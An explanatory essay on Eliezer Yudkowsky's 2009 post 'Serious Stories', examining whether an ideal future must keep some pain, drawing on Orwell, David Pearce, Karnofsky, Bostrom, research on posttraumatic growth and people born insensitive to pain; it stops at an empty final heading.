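# Yudkowsky's "Serious Stories": must an ideal future keep suffering for lives to be meaningful?

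## What does "Serious Stories" argue?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, posted *Serious Stories* online on 8 January 2009. It is about pain in an ideal future. According to manuals for novelists, a story needs conflict and characters who are hurting. Yudkowsky wondered whether lives need the same thing, in which case nobody would want to live in a world without pain. He compared a future without the kinds of pain that destroy people to one without any pain. He felt drawn to the first but ended the post undecided.

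Pain is the sensation or emotion that signals harm, while suffering is the experience of that pain as intrinsically unpleasant. Yudkowsky mostly uses "pain" for both, and he includes heartbreak and guilt in the term as well as burned fingers.

### Fun Theory and Orwell's puzzle

The post belongs to the Fun Theory Sequence, a series of blog posts from December 2008 and January 2009. Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make life worth living once people have solved today's severe problems. *Fun Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives his practical reasons for the project. If nobody can imagine a future they would want, fewer people will work to bring one about, and opponents of life extension can keep using the prospect of endless boredom as a knockdown argument. He also wanted an answer to theodicy, the attempt to justify why God permits evil. Someone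 who can describe a world better than ours even in freedom and self-reliance has good grounds for denying that a benevolent designer made this one. Finally, he wanted to show that a good life has many separate parts. A planner who maximized only pleasure would leave people in permanent bliss, with no other experiences.

Yudkowsky uses "eutopia" for a future that is truly good to live in and "utopia" for one that only sounds good. *Serious Stories* opens with the complaint that every utopia so far, in philosophy, fiction or religion, has been a place you wouldn't want to live. He credits George Orwell with much the same observation, and a good part of the puzzle comes from him. Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), published his essay in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*. The Orwell Foundation's *Essays and other works* lists it as "Can Socialists be Happy?", but Yudkowsky uses its other title,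 "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun".

Orwell thinks the Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, are convincingly happy because they have enough to eat for once and because Christmas comes only once a year. He then lists many depictions of perfect happiness that fail. H. G. Wells abolished war, dirt, disease and overwork in his novels, as everyone wants, but produced a world that people actively want to avoid. Jonathan Swift could attack human society fiercely, but the wise horses he admired in *Gulliver's Travels* are dreary. Preachers can terrify a congregation with Hell but fall back on words like "bliss" to describe Heaven. Orwell argues that these depictions fail because happiness depends on contrast. Overworked peasants imagined Heaven as endless rest, but eternal rest leaves nothing to rest from. He compares utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks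 happiness consists in not having toothache.

*Serious Stories* quotes Orwell's central passage, including its image of a poor family eating a roast goose, and Yudkowsky takes it as a hypothesis about why utopia is impossible "in literature and reality". That is a little stronger than what Orwell wrote. Orwell was writing about writers and readers when he said that people seem unable to describe happiness except by contrast, "nor perhaps to imagine" it. Only the toothache passage, where he adds that utopian writers want to prolong something "valuable because it was temporary", comes near to saying that permanent happiness would fail in fact. He proposed that the real aim of socialism is human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product, and that nobody should try to foresee the result in detail. Yudkowsky accepted Orwell's diagnosis but tried to work out what a happy future would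 be like in detail.

### The genie and the end of all stories

When he was younger, Yudkowsky thought that authors had an excuse for never describing a eutopia. He pictured a good AI as a safe genie that grants individuals' wishes. Anyone with a problem would wish it away, so a good Singularity (the transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than people) would be the end of all stories. This gave him what he calls a "quiet, nagging doubt", which he ignored.

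In *Fun Theory*, written seven years earlier, Yudkowsky (2002) took a version of the old position. He argued that minds beyond the human level need never run out of fun, because new and harder problems open up as intelligence grows. But he told authors that they still could not write a post-Singularity story, because readers' emotions evolved for a hostile universe. People in a friendly universe would need their emotions adjusted, so unadjusted readers would find stories about them flat. That reaction would not show whether those people's lives were good, and he wrote that life loses no meaning if you are never afraid of snakes.

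Even then, it bothered Yudkowsky that doing something really generous for a person you love seems to require that some people are sometimes unhappy, because the person has to badly want something they can't get alone. He considered "managed unhappiness", a limited amount kept in the world to make such acts possible, but left open whether a more elegant solution exists.

By 2009 Yudkowsky had decided that even a safe genie was a bad idea. He gave reasons in *Free to Optimize*, which he posted six days before "Serious Stories". A much stronger mind can help you so thoroughly that your future no longer depends on your choices, or you can trust it so much that you stop using your own strength. Suppose an AI wants you to make at least a million dollars, foresees that you will earn $999,750, and gives you the missing $250. Your effort made no difference to the result, because the AI would have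 given you the full million if you had done nothing. An AI that gave you a flat million and left you to earn the $999,750 on top would help you more and interfere less, because every dollar you earned would add to your total. Yudkowsky thought the least harmful form of help was a world with better rules, stable enough for people to understand and use, and no meddling gods.

After Yudkowsky turned against the genie, he took a different view of his inability to think of a single story he would want to read about the genie's world. It might have pointed him to the reason he would not want to live there.

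### From writing advice to an argument about lives

The writing advice comes from two American novelists. Yudkowsky quotes Orson Scott Card as saying that stories are about people's pain, and Jack Bickham as saying that every scene must end in disaster. Bickham's line is a standard part of his teaching, and Penguin Random House's page for his manual *Scene & Structure* says readers will see why "every scene should end in disaster". But the rule is milder than it sounds. Dacus (2016), in *Blogging through Scene Structure*, quotes Bickham's explanation that he usually means a final twist that is disastrous for whatever the character was trying to achieve in that scene, and seldom an earthquake or a plane crash. For example, a scene could end in disaster without anyone being in agony if a detective arrives to find that the witness has left town.

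Yudkowsky then made himself consider an argument he disliked, because it smelled to him of hostility to technology and of theodicy. It has two premises:

1. A world where nothing goes wrong, or where nobody feels pain or sorrow, contains no stories worth reading.
2. A world you would not want to read about is a world where you would not want to live.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is "Into each eudaimonic life a little pain must fall", where "eudaimonic" means flourishing or truly worth living. The two premises imply something slightly weaker, that a world people want to live in must contain some pain. They concern whole worlds rather than each life, so a world in which a few people suffered and most never did would satisfy them. The first premise also combines two conditions, things going wrong and people hurting, and Bickham's advice supports only the first condition.

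Yudkowsky himself raises the main doubt about whether the premises are true as soon as he has stated them, which is that nobody wants the lives in the stories people most admire. He lists the *Iliad*, *Romeo and Juliet*, *The Godfather* and several others, and asks whether any of them is not tragic. As a child he could not write fiction because he let things go well for his characters, as he wanted them to in real life. Card taught him that things have to go wrong for characters, and Bickham later taught him that this applies within each scene too. He concludes that the best story and the best life meet different criteria, and points out that most people's lives don't seem emptier because no assassins have shot at them lately.

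Yudkowsky also considers what happens when an author breaks the rule. He thinks old or very successful authors tend to go back to writing as he did as a child. He calls this "Elder Author Syndrome" and counts Card as an example. In these stories, the hero beats the villain with a snap of the fingers, or the villain apologizes before the battle and everyone is friends again. Reading such a story feels to him like a fingernail on a blackboard. This raises the question of whether a life in which everything went right would feel like that to the person living it.

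Yudkowsky offers two answers. The first is that stories may need only striving, meaning sustained effort toward a goal that might not be reached, whether or not it hurts. The bad stories would then lack effort rather than pain, and he remarks that someone might test this. The second is that the fingernail feeling may be a pointless quirk of the human brain, which a civilization able to edit brains could delete. Either answer would defeat the argument, but he develops neither and goes on to ask why great stories should be tragic.

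### Why tragedy might be louder

His explanation starts from the claim that intense pain is far easier to produce than equally intense pleasure. He writes that a novice can cause agony with one kick, while a comparably strong good feeling would take a highly skilled lover hours to produce. While reading about Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches, he looked up the instruments that interrogators used on them. He knows of no ordinary way to make a person feel as good as those instruments made people hurt. Psychologists have measured a smaller asymmetry, in which losing $50 or a coffee mug hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as the equivalent gain pleases, but Yudkowsky thinks the gap between sex and torture is much larger than a factor of two.

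He has no measurements for that deeper gap, and says that he speaks partly outside his experience. In comments on a 2013 rerun of *Serious Stories*, readers disagreed about where the gap comes from. One compared flourishing to truth, since both are small targets in a large space and so are easy to miss. Another replied that the two targets are probably the same size and that humans are just "built facing that direction". Yudkowsky's wording fits the second reader better, since he keeps adding that this is how people are constructed now. He wishes it were otherwise, but then hesitates. A torture victim will do anything to make the pain stop, and he wonders whether people would do anything to continue an equally strong pleasure.

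The imbalance matters because readers are so distant from the characters on a page that an author has to exaggerate every event and feeling, to about ten times natural volume, before it has any effect. Pain can reach that volume, but perhaps happiness "can't shout loud enough". If so, the taste for tragedy reflects the limits of present human pleasure and has little to do with what makes a life good. Yudkowsky adds that maybe those limits are what needs fixing. This is his strongest objection to the second premise, because readers would then be rejecting fictional happy worlds for a reason that would not trouble anyone living in them.

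That leaves Orwell's worry about contrast, that if people got rid of the worst experiences, the mildest remaining one might become the new torture. The worry is meaningless for an ideal decision-maker, which ranks its options by expected utility, because adding a trillion to the utility of every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged. Humans do rescale their pleasures, and someone who remembers starving enjoys bread more than someone raised on cake. But humans have separate brain circuits for reward and punishment, and Yudkowsky had never heard that people born unable to feel pain find a shortage of pleasure unbearable. He guesses that engineers could one day remove both pain and the rescaling.

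### Two futures

The British philosopher David Pearce, who wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), had already proposed doing this. He defends abolitionism, the view that we should use technology to end all suffering in sentient life, including animals. He would replace pain with what he calls gradients of bliss. People would still be motivated to choose one thing over another because some states would be better than others, but all of them would be pleasant. He predicts that the world's last unpleasant experience will be an event with a precise date. Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is "very probably right" that suffering can be ended this way, but doubts whether people want it. He also suspects that the usual reasons for refusing are mostly attachment to the status quo.

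Yudkowsky rules out leaving things as they are. He argues that no god designed the world, so we have no reason to think it contains exactly the right amount of pain, and it is hard to believe it contains too little.

He sketches an alternative, the path of courage, in which people would remove the kind of pain that grinds down and destroys a mind, and would make minds stronger so that the remaining pain was less frightening. This would end starvation, AIDS, torture and the accumulated weariness that drives people to think of suicide. People would still feel the pain that keeps a finger out of the fire, the pain of having put a friend's finger there, and the pain of a break-up. There would be broken legs and broken hearts "but no broken people", and pain would no longer outweigh pleasure. People today could write stories about that world, and its inhabitants could read our stories.

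Yudkowsky admits that this is the future that appeals to him. His stated reason is that he is wary of deleting large parts of human nature, because he does not know how many can be removed before the rest collapses into something much simpler that only maximizes expected pleasure.

He then questions his own preference, since he has not lived both ways. He may just be afraid of a world as strange as a painless one, which would be an ironic reason to choose the path of courage. Or that path may attract him only because it is the smaller change, and what counts as small depends on where you start. Children who grew up without cancer or slavery would not think of these as evils already conquered. They would look at the worst thing left, perhaps the heartbreak of a lover who stops loving them, and might want to end that too. *Romeo and Juliet* might come to seem a relic. He asks whether there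 is any point in delaying the last step if that is where things are heading, and ends the post with "I don't know."

Yudkowsky has said which future he prefers, but he doesn't know whether the path of courage is a place to stop or only a stage on the way to Pearce's world.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 26 January 2009 in *31 Laws of Fun*, a digest of the whole sequence for would-be authors and futurists. The twenty-fourth law repeats the imbalance and the two paths, and adds that in the milder future, penalties would be proportionate to mistakes. Touching a hot stove might still raise a painful blister, but a moment's inattention would no longer disable anyone for life. He is now firm on only one point about the painless future, that "fictional stories cannot take the second path," whatever its merits in reality.

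That keeps the first premise as a rule for writers but implicitly drops the second, since a world that doesn't work for fiction may still be good to live in. It also reverses the 2002 advice, because Yudkowsky now thinks an author can set a story in a eutopia. The plot cannot be about an invading dark lord, so the author has to find something less terrible for people to care about. He promises that life will never become boringly easy for the characters as long as they can make things difficult for each other.

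## Does a good life need what a good story needs?

Yudkowsky guessed that stories may need only striving, and commenters on *Serious Stories* offered some test cases. A full counterexample to the first premise would be a story worth reading, set in a world where nothing goes wrong and nobody feels pain or sorrow. Most of the commenters' examples are good stories, but they are set in worlds with plenty of pain.

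### Stories without pain

One commenter mostly rewatches comedies, such as *Airplane!* and *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, and points out that *Lysistrata* is still funny after more than 2,000 years. This counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that all the great stories are tragedies. But the women in *Lysistrata* are trying to end a war, and people keep beating up Don Quixote, another of the commenter's comic heroes. *The Shawshank Redemption*, which the commenter cites for its happy ending, takes place in a prison. These stories show that a great story can be funny or end happily, which is consistent with the first premise.

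Wonder is more promising. Another commenter thinks that a story needs suspense and strong emotional reactions, and that a lot of science fiction gets them from strange worlds and from ideas fitting together. The commenter's example is "The Egg", a very short story by Andy Weir in which a man who has just died meets God and learns that he is every person who has ever lived. The commenter says it has no pain or conflict, which is not quite right, since the man died in a car crash and left a family behind. But people read on to find out what God will tell him, and a writer could set a similar discovery in a world without fatal accidents. It may be hard to hold readers' interest this way for a whole novel.

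A third commenter, who was planning a novel set after a good Singularity, proposes using the reader's uncertainty as the source of conflict. Teague, one of the characters, helped build the AI that saved everyone. He buys a hoverpack, enjoys it for a while, notices that he has stopped having fun, and starts looking for a new way to help people. He is in no danger, but readers don't know whether he will find one.

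This would not be enough for some readers. Several commenters discuss Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, whose characters can expect to live until the heat death of the universe. Two liked it. Another acknowledged that it had striving in it but got bored and stopped reading, because no dilemma seemed to matter much without the threat of death.

Film audiences do seem to pay to watch characters in trouble. The forum post *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story* describes doctoral research in which its author scored every scene in the 20 most profitable films, adding a point when a character won and subtracting one when the character lost. By this count, the villain usually finished ahead. The author admits that there are many other ways to score a scene. A character can also lose a scene just by failing to get something, so the result supports Bickham's rule about setbacks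 more than Card's rule about pain.

The first premise is therefore too strong, but it seems right that readers need to care about something whose outcome is uncertain. This would explain why Yudkowsky can't stand stories in which everything goes right, and it doesn't require anyone to suffer.

### Reading about a world and living in it

The second premise is that a world that isn't worth reading about isn't worth living in. A counterexample would be a world that is good to live in but dull to read about. Yudkowsky points out that nobody wants the lives in the most admired stories, but this only shows that some worlds are good to read about and bad to live in.

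A commenter calls the fictional universes he knows great places to visit, and reads because he wants to see people face real obstacles and feel the pain. For himself, he wants to sit at a computer doing accounting and have "just a life of quiet", though few people would read a novel about that. Someone else would happily live in the world of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* in the thousands of years before the book starts, but not during the story.

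It makes sense that someone might enjoy reading about danger but avoid it in real life. One commenter suggests that painful stories have literary value because readers can bear the pain in them. Readers can also stop whenever they like, which the characters can't do. What people like to read is therefore weak evidence of what they want to happen to them.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias, some taken from existing writings and some his own. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he reports that none averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. Single features did much better. In his follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, "no one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict" each scored at least 4.5. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same pattern in *The path to utopia*, a 2024 interview on the Clearer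 Thinking podcast. He said that the present world without childhood leukemia seems simply better, but that if you keep adding improvements, the result eventually stops being attractive, much like having too much plastic surgery.

Karnofsky thinks utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict. They sound homogeneous because an author who describes daily life in detail has to choose a way of living, and any one way suits only a small part of the population. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so an invented world always seems to be missing something. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community, where people work four hours a day and have plenty of time for music and tennis. Each sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement on life today,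 but when he pictures the place he sees fake smiles.

Of the three faults, only dullness is related to the rule that stories need conflict. The other two come from trying to fit a world into a few pages, and the people living there would not notice them. The survey gives this modest support. The most popular utopia left people free to do whatever they wanted, and its description said little about their days, but the descriptions differed in other ways too.

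Karnofsky partly agrees with the second premise when it comes to dullness. He thinks people get satisfaction and meaning from overcoming challenges or just contending with them, that much humor is at someone's expense, and that people become close by working or suffering together. A world without any of this might be worse. So *Visualizing Utopia* describes a range of worlds, from today's world without cancer to one of constant pleasure for everyone. In one world between these, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and violence does no lasting damage. People there compete to make art, games and scientific discoveries, and many fail and are disappointed or jealous. In a variant, nearly everyone has become much calmer through meditation and suffers far less from failure. Karnofsky finds that variant a little duller and more alien.

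One of the artworks he imagines is a "song" that takes about fifty years to hear. The listener lives through the first fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a long marriage that slowly and painfully falls apart, then walks into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right song. The listener has chosen to live through this story, including the heartbreak, although nobody in that world has to.

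Karnofsky's favorite option is a waiting room with a door to each of these worlds and a way to come back and choose again. He concludes that fictional utopias seem creepy because our imagination is limited. He also thinks people are right to resist a very different world unless they have reached it one step at a time. His argument is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a described utopia would be awful to live in, but only a weak reason to think the utopia would be good. Karnofsky calls his own confidence a "faith in the unseen".

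### From worlds to individual lives

Both premises, even if true, are about whole worlds, but Yudkowsky's conclusion is about each life. The commenter who would live in fictional worlds as long as he isn't the main character relies on this difference, since he wants the story to happen to other people.

The argument would apply to individual lives if its premises were that a life without pain is not worth reading about, and that a life not worth reading about is not worth living. The second premise is much harder to believe than the one it replaces. Almost no one has a biography written about them, and nobody concludes from this that almost all lives are worthless. The premise would also imply that a disaster could improve your life by making it more interesting to read about.

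If the argument is that a world needs pain, rather than each life, its defenders have to say who should feel it. Card, whose advice about hurting characters helped to start the argument, wrote a novel about this, *The Worthing Saga*. In one commenter's summary, a few people with special powers protect everyone else from pain, then stop because they decide that such a world has no stories.

### Does hardship make people grow?

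Hardship might still benefit people for reasons that have nothing to do with stories. Many people believe it makes you stronger or wiser. Psychologists call this posttraumatic growth, and survivors often report it. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) cites a review in which 58 to 83 percent of participants said they had grown.

Most of these reports come from questionnaires that people fill in after the event. A typical item asks whether they feel closer to others as a result of a disaster. To answer correctly, they would have to compare their relationships now with what they were like before and work out how much of the difference was due to the disaster, which few people can do. Mangelsdorf and colleagues describe a 2009 study that compared people's estimates of how much they had developed with separate measurements over time. The two were related only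 for spirituality, and people tended to overestimate their development.

The three psychologists therefore combined only studies that had measured people repeatedly instead of relying on their memory of change. They found 122, with 98,436 participants, covering both good and bad events. They also distinguished growth from recovery. A father who withdraws from his friends after his child dies and later returns to them has recovered, but he has grown only if those friendships become better than they were before.

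In the studies that began before the event, self-esteem, relationships and mastery tended to improve after both good and bad events. The team found no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect, and no growth in meaning or spirituality. In most of the studies that had a control group, people who went through the event did not differ significantly from those who didn't, so the event may not have caused the improvement, since people often mature as they get older anyway.

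This is fairly strong evidence against the belief that suffering has a special power to improve people. It can't establish causation, because researchers can't randomly assign people to lose a child or become a grandparent, and the people who do may be different to begin with. The studies also had no group of people who had never suffered, so a life that was painless from the start could still lack something that every participant already had.

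One theory is that trauma leads to growth by shattering a person's basic beliefs, which they then have to rebuild. But Mangelsdorf and colleagues cite other psychologists who suggest that any sufficiently unusual experience, good or bad, could do this. If they are right, a eutopia would need surprises more than trauma.

The severity of distress may also matter. *Growing through adversity* (2025), a meta-analysis of children and adolescents, found that posttraumatic stress symptoms can exist alongside growth but that very severe symptoms may hinder it. If so, removing the pain that destroys people would prevent little growth and might even allow more, which fits the path of courage. But growth could instead be what reduces the symptoms.

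### Effort that doesn't hurt

If pain doesn't improve people, perhaps striving does. But striving could replace pain in a painless world only if effort didn't have to be unpleasant. Most people avoid effort when they can, but according to *The pleasure of effort*, they can learn to like it. Rats and children rewarded for a hard task later persisted longer than those rewarded for an easy one. In newer experiments, adults did memory tasks of varying difficulty while researchers measured how hard their hearts were working and based rewards on that measure of effort, regardless of how well people did. Participants rewarded this way were more willing to take on effortful tasks afterward. The explanation is ordinary conditioning, in which effort becomes attractive because something good has repeatedly followed it.

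Practice alone may not be enough to make people value effort. Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026), in *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, assigned 62 young adults to eight weeks of intense jump training or to a control group, and gave everyone cycling tests before and after. The training did not make people value physical effort more or make them more willing to exert themselves. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a small effect.

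These experiments test whether people like and choose effort, and someone could enjoy effort without finding life more meaningful. They do show that people's dislike of effort is not fixed, which makes striving without suffering more plausible, at least for short laboratory tasks.

### Striving when nothing needs doing

Striving also needs a goal. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) starts by assuming that people have built superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and that everything has gone well. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. This would affect more than jobs. Hammerton (2024), a philosopher who reviewed the book, gives the example of tiny robots that exercise your body while you sleep and brain editing that makes studying pointless. Bostrom asks, in an earlier version of his page for the book,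 what a racing greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if it caught it.

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He then lists things that could make life good without such needs. One is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly. Another is what he calls experience texture, the content that accompanies the pleasure, such as appreciating beauty or understanding a truth. Neither involves doing anything, so he adds artificial purpose. For example, golfers make their game possible by choosing an arbitrary goal and forbidding themselves to carry the ball to the hole. A reader of *Serious Stories* had made a similar point fifteen years earlier. He enjoys carving wood and playing chess, and doesn't mind that an AI would be better at them, because plenty of people already are.

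Some people will find such purposes fake. Bostrom replies that other people can give you real ones. If you care about a friend, and your friend wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. He admits that the bare example is "a bit hokey" but thinks traditions work much the same way, because a tradition hasn't continued if robots perform the rituals. He also expects people to notice subtler values, such as honoring their ancestors, once urgent problems no longer hide them, just as stars become visible when the sun goes down.

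Bostrom treats interestingness as a separate value, which bears on the second premise. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a passage in which he grants that a few decades of study might use up what is interesting in Shakespeare. The enjoyment of a cup of tea, he says, is renewable, and the 162,330th cup may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. A story about all those cups would bore its readers. But if Bostrom is right about the tea, a life can stay good long after it stops being interesting, and a reader's boredom is a poor guide to whether that life is good for the person living it.

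Meaning is a harder case. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a life is meaningful only if it is directed toward the good in a way that produces value, which people whose efforts are redundant can't do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good isn't enough, and develops a theory on which it can be. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't say how to weigh lost meaning against gains in pleasure and beauty, which you would need to know to decide whether the exchange is worth it.

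The Astral Codex Ten reviewer complains instead that Bostrom included several short stories in the book but set none of them in his utopia. He thinks a fair test of such a vision is whether someone can write a story about people in it whose lives look happy and meaningful from outside, and he isn't sure he could. This is a more modest use of fiction than the second premise, since failing the test would not prove that the world was bad. But trying to write the story forces an author to work out what people there would do all day.

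The reviewer finds a problem when he tries this with sports. He doubts that weightlifting would still be a sport if a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you will be able to lift in two years. The prediction would remove the uncertainty without changing how much anything hurts. He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the machines will not rescue anyone. A climber on Everest could then die, though the reviewer wonders what should happen if someone falls into a crevasse and screams that they have changed their mind.

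In golf and chess, success can be uncertain even though no one risks death. But people also have to care whether they succeed, and those who care are usually disappointed when they fail. Yudkowsky would count a bad enough disappointment as pain. One of his commenters thought such pain was unavoidable, because real accomplishments need real obstacles, real obstacles need real consequences, and "real consequences require pain". The last step is doubtful. Losing a chess game is a real consequence for someone who wanted to win, and it could matter to them without hurting if a mind can treat failure as worse than success, and learn from it, without suffering.

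## Could pain be removed without losing what it does?

A chess player who minds losing without suffering from it would need a mind that works differently from ours. Changing minds this way brings back the worry that a discomfort as mild as a speck of dust in the eye would feel like torture to someone who had never felt anything worse.

### Adding a trillion

Yudkowsky thought the worry meaningless for an ideal decision-maker, which gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If outcomes A, B and C are worth 0, 6 and 10, an even gamble between A and C is worth 5, so the decision-maker prefers to have B for certain. If a trillion is added to all three, the gamble is worth 1,000,000,000,005 and B is worth 1,000,000,000,006, so B is still better by 1. Every other choice also stays the same, because adding a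 constant to each outcome adds it to each average. Only the intervals between outcomes matter to this decision-maker, so it makes no sense to ask whether the lowest outcome is unbearable.

The question makes sense for people because human brains have partly separate circuits for reward and punishment, so a pleasure can be smaller than usual without hurting. A dull meal and a burned hand are both worse than a good meal, but only the burn is painful. This suggests that if torture were eliminated, milder experiences would not automatically become a new torture.

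On the other hand, pleasure and distress tend to fade as people get used to new circumstances, which is called hedonic adaptation. Renstrom (2018), in *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, explains that it is usually compared to a treadmill because people who earn more and buy nicer things also come to want more, and end up about as happy as before. If engineers removed this tendency, as Yudkowsky guesses they could, every roast goose would be as delightful as the last, even to someone who had never gone hungry. He notes that this comes close to removing boredom, and he considers boredom indispensable, but he thinks people could keep enjoying an old pleasure while still looking for better ones.

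### People who feel no pain

Yudkowsky's evidence from humans was congenital insensitivity to pain, a condition in which people feel no pain from birth. One cause is a mutation in both copies of SCN9A, a gene for part of a channel that carries signals in pain-sensing nerves. People with this form also have no sense of smell, but are otherwise healthy and of normal intelligence, according to the geneticist Geoff Woods (2012) in *Congenital Insensitivity/Indifference to Pain*. About 20 cases of the condition have been reported, and repeated injuries often shorten these people's lives (MedlinePlus, *Congenital insensitivity to pain*).

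*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a paper on SCN9A mutations, describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the damage. At four she broke a bone in her foot. Because she didn't seem to be in pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone took an X-ray. Adults taught her and reasoned with her, and by five she had learned not to bite her fingers. Explanation can provide some of the protection that pain does, though it came too late to prevent her early injuries.

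Adults with the condition can have families. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* describes a woman with three children who felt no pain in childbirth or from appendicitis. Ambition and a sense of meaning are harder to learn about from such papers, because geneticists write them to explain injuries and mutations. The condition removes only bodily pain. The British girl gets upset when she sees blood, and nothing about her suggests that she is immune to guilt or heartbreak.

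The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues studied sympathy in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) and later scanned patients' brains while the patients watched other people in pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond to a person's own pain, were active both in the patients and in people with normal pain. But only the patients showed a link between their empathy scores and activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. The patients may have worked out what someone was going through, while the others partly felt it.

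*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that these brain regions respond to anything important, so their activity doesn't prove sympathy. Accounts of what the patients feel conflict. *Pain suffering and the self* describes them as distressed by images of bodily damage, whereas *The Anatomy of Suffering* describes their responses to other people's pain as blunted. Some sympathy seems to survive without any experience of pain, but it may be weaker or depend more on thought.

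### Pain that doesn't bother anyone

Pain asymbolia is closer to what Pearce wants. People with this condition, typically after a brain injury, can say where a pain is and how strong it is, but they don't mind it. Commenters on *Serious Stories* disagreed about how well people with asymbolia manage. One called the forms of brain damage that stop people caring about negative stimuli "extraordinarily crippling". Another replied that this might be true of other conditions, such as aboulia (a loss of will), but that nobody had shown it was true of asymbolia. A third described a girl with asymbolia who was mostly blind from injuries she had done to herself.

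This is hard to settle because MedlinePlus lists "asymbolia for pain" as another name for congenital insensitivity, so the girl may not have felt pain at all. Age also matters, because adults who stop minding pain after a brain injury have already learned to be careful around stoves, while a child has not. Asymbolia shows that a person can feel pain without suffering, but the commenters had no evidence about whether people with it stay ambitious, love their families or find their lives meaningful.

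### Jo Cameron

Much of the recent interest in ending suffering comes from the case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish former teacher. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) reported her case without naming her in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*. At 66 she had a hand operation that most people find very painful. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and needed only paracetamol, even after the nerve block wore off. After an earlier hip replacement, her rating had gone above 0 only once, to 1. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she told the researchers that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

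Cameron had broken a wrist and had often cut or burned herself, sometimes noticing only when she smelled her flesh burning. She said her wounds healed quickly and left little or no scar, and popular accounts repeat this, but the doctors who examined her found multiple scars on her arms and hands. She also reported forgetting words mid-sentence and misplacing her keys.

Cameron has a common genetic variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. She also has a rare deletion in FAAH-OUT, a stretch of DNA next to the FAAH gene. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects. Her son has only the deletion and is somewhat insensitive to pain, but less so than she is.

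Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, made a similar deletion in lab-grown human cells, which cut the output of the FAAH gene by about half. This is good evidence that the deletion reduces FAAH. The researchers also found that the activity of more than 1,100 genes differed at least twofold between Cameron's skin cells and cells from four other women. The study doesn't show which of these other changes, if any, explains her mood, and some may have nothing to do with the deletion.

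It isn't certain that these genes explain her insensitivity. In *Profile*, a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a Twitter user's informal analysis of the UK Biobank, a large health database. The user found a few other people with Cameron's combination, none of whom were unusually resistant to pain. The evidence is better that the common variant has a small effect. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* cites a study of more than 900 women having breast cancer surgery, in which those with two copies of it were less sensitive to cold pain.

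Whatever the cause, Cameron's life is the best available evidence about what a person can keep while suffering very little. Alexander reports that she was known for her patience with very difficult students, has married twice and is close to her two children. She goes to political protests and cries at sad films. This counts strongly against the idea that anyone who suffers so little must be cold or passive. Her response to her first husband's suicide is harder to interpret. She went back to work the day after the funeral, and said that when you can no longer help someone, you have to help everyone else. She may have loved him without feeling agony at his death, or losing him may have affected her less than it would affect most people.

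Her work and protests suggest that she has goals, but a short biography can't show how meaningful her life feels to her. The two questionnaires cover only the previous two weeks, so the claim that she has been calm all her life rests largely on her own memory. She is also one person, and researchers noticed her because she was doing well. They would not have found someone with the same biology who had died young in an accident.

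### Losses and contrast

Yudkowsky's claim that losses hurt 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please comes from experiments on choices. For example, many people refuse a bet with even odds of winning or losing $100 unless the possible win is raised to about $200. A 2024 meta-analysis by the economist Alexander Brown and three colleagues pooled 607 estimates of this ratio and found an average just under 2. But people can refuse a bet out of caution without expecting the loss to feel twice as bad. The ratio also doesn't show that anyone needs pain, since a mind could give losses double weight while having only pleasant feelings.

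The claim that enjoyment requires contrast is partly right. Because people adapt, a change for the better usually feels better than staying in a good situation, but it doesn't follow that the change has to start from something painful. Renstrom thinks sadness makes happiness more powerful, and asks whether happiness would still be happiness if it were everyone's default state. But she also describes hyperthymic people, who are consistently happy by temperament. If enjoyment depended on misery, they should enjoy life less than other people.

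Cameron is also evidence against the dust-speck worry. If it were right, she should find small discomforts terrible after more than six decades with hardly any pain, but very hot chili peppers give her only a "pleasant glow". Her nervous system is unusual, though, so her case can't show what would happen to people with ordinary ones if only the worst pains were gone. People on the path of courage would be in that position unless they changed how they adapt. They might well complain more about small things, but adaptation means returning to one's usual mood, which is very different from feeling an irritation as agony.

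### How gradients of bliss would work

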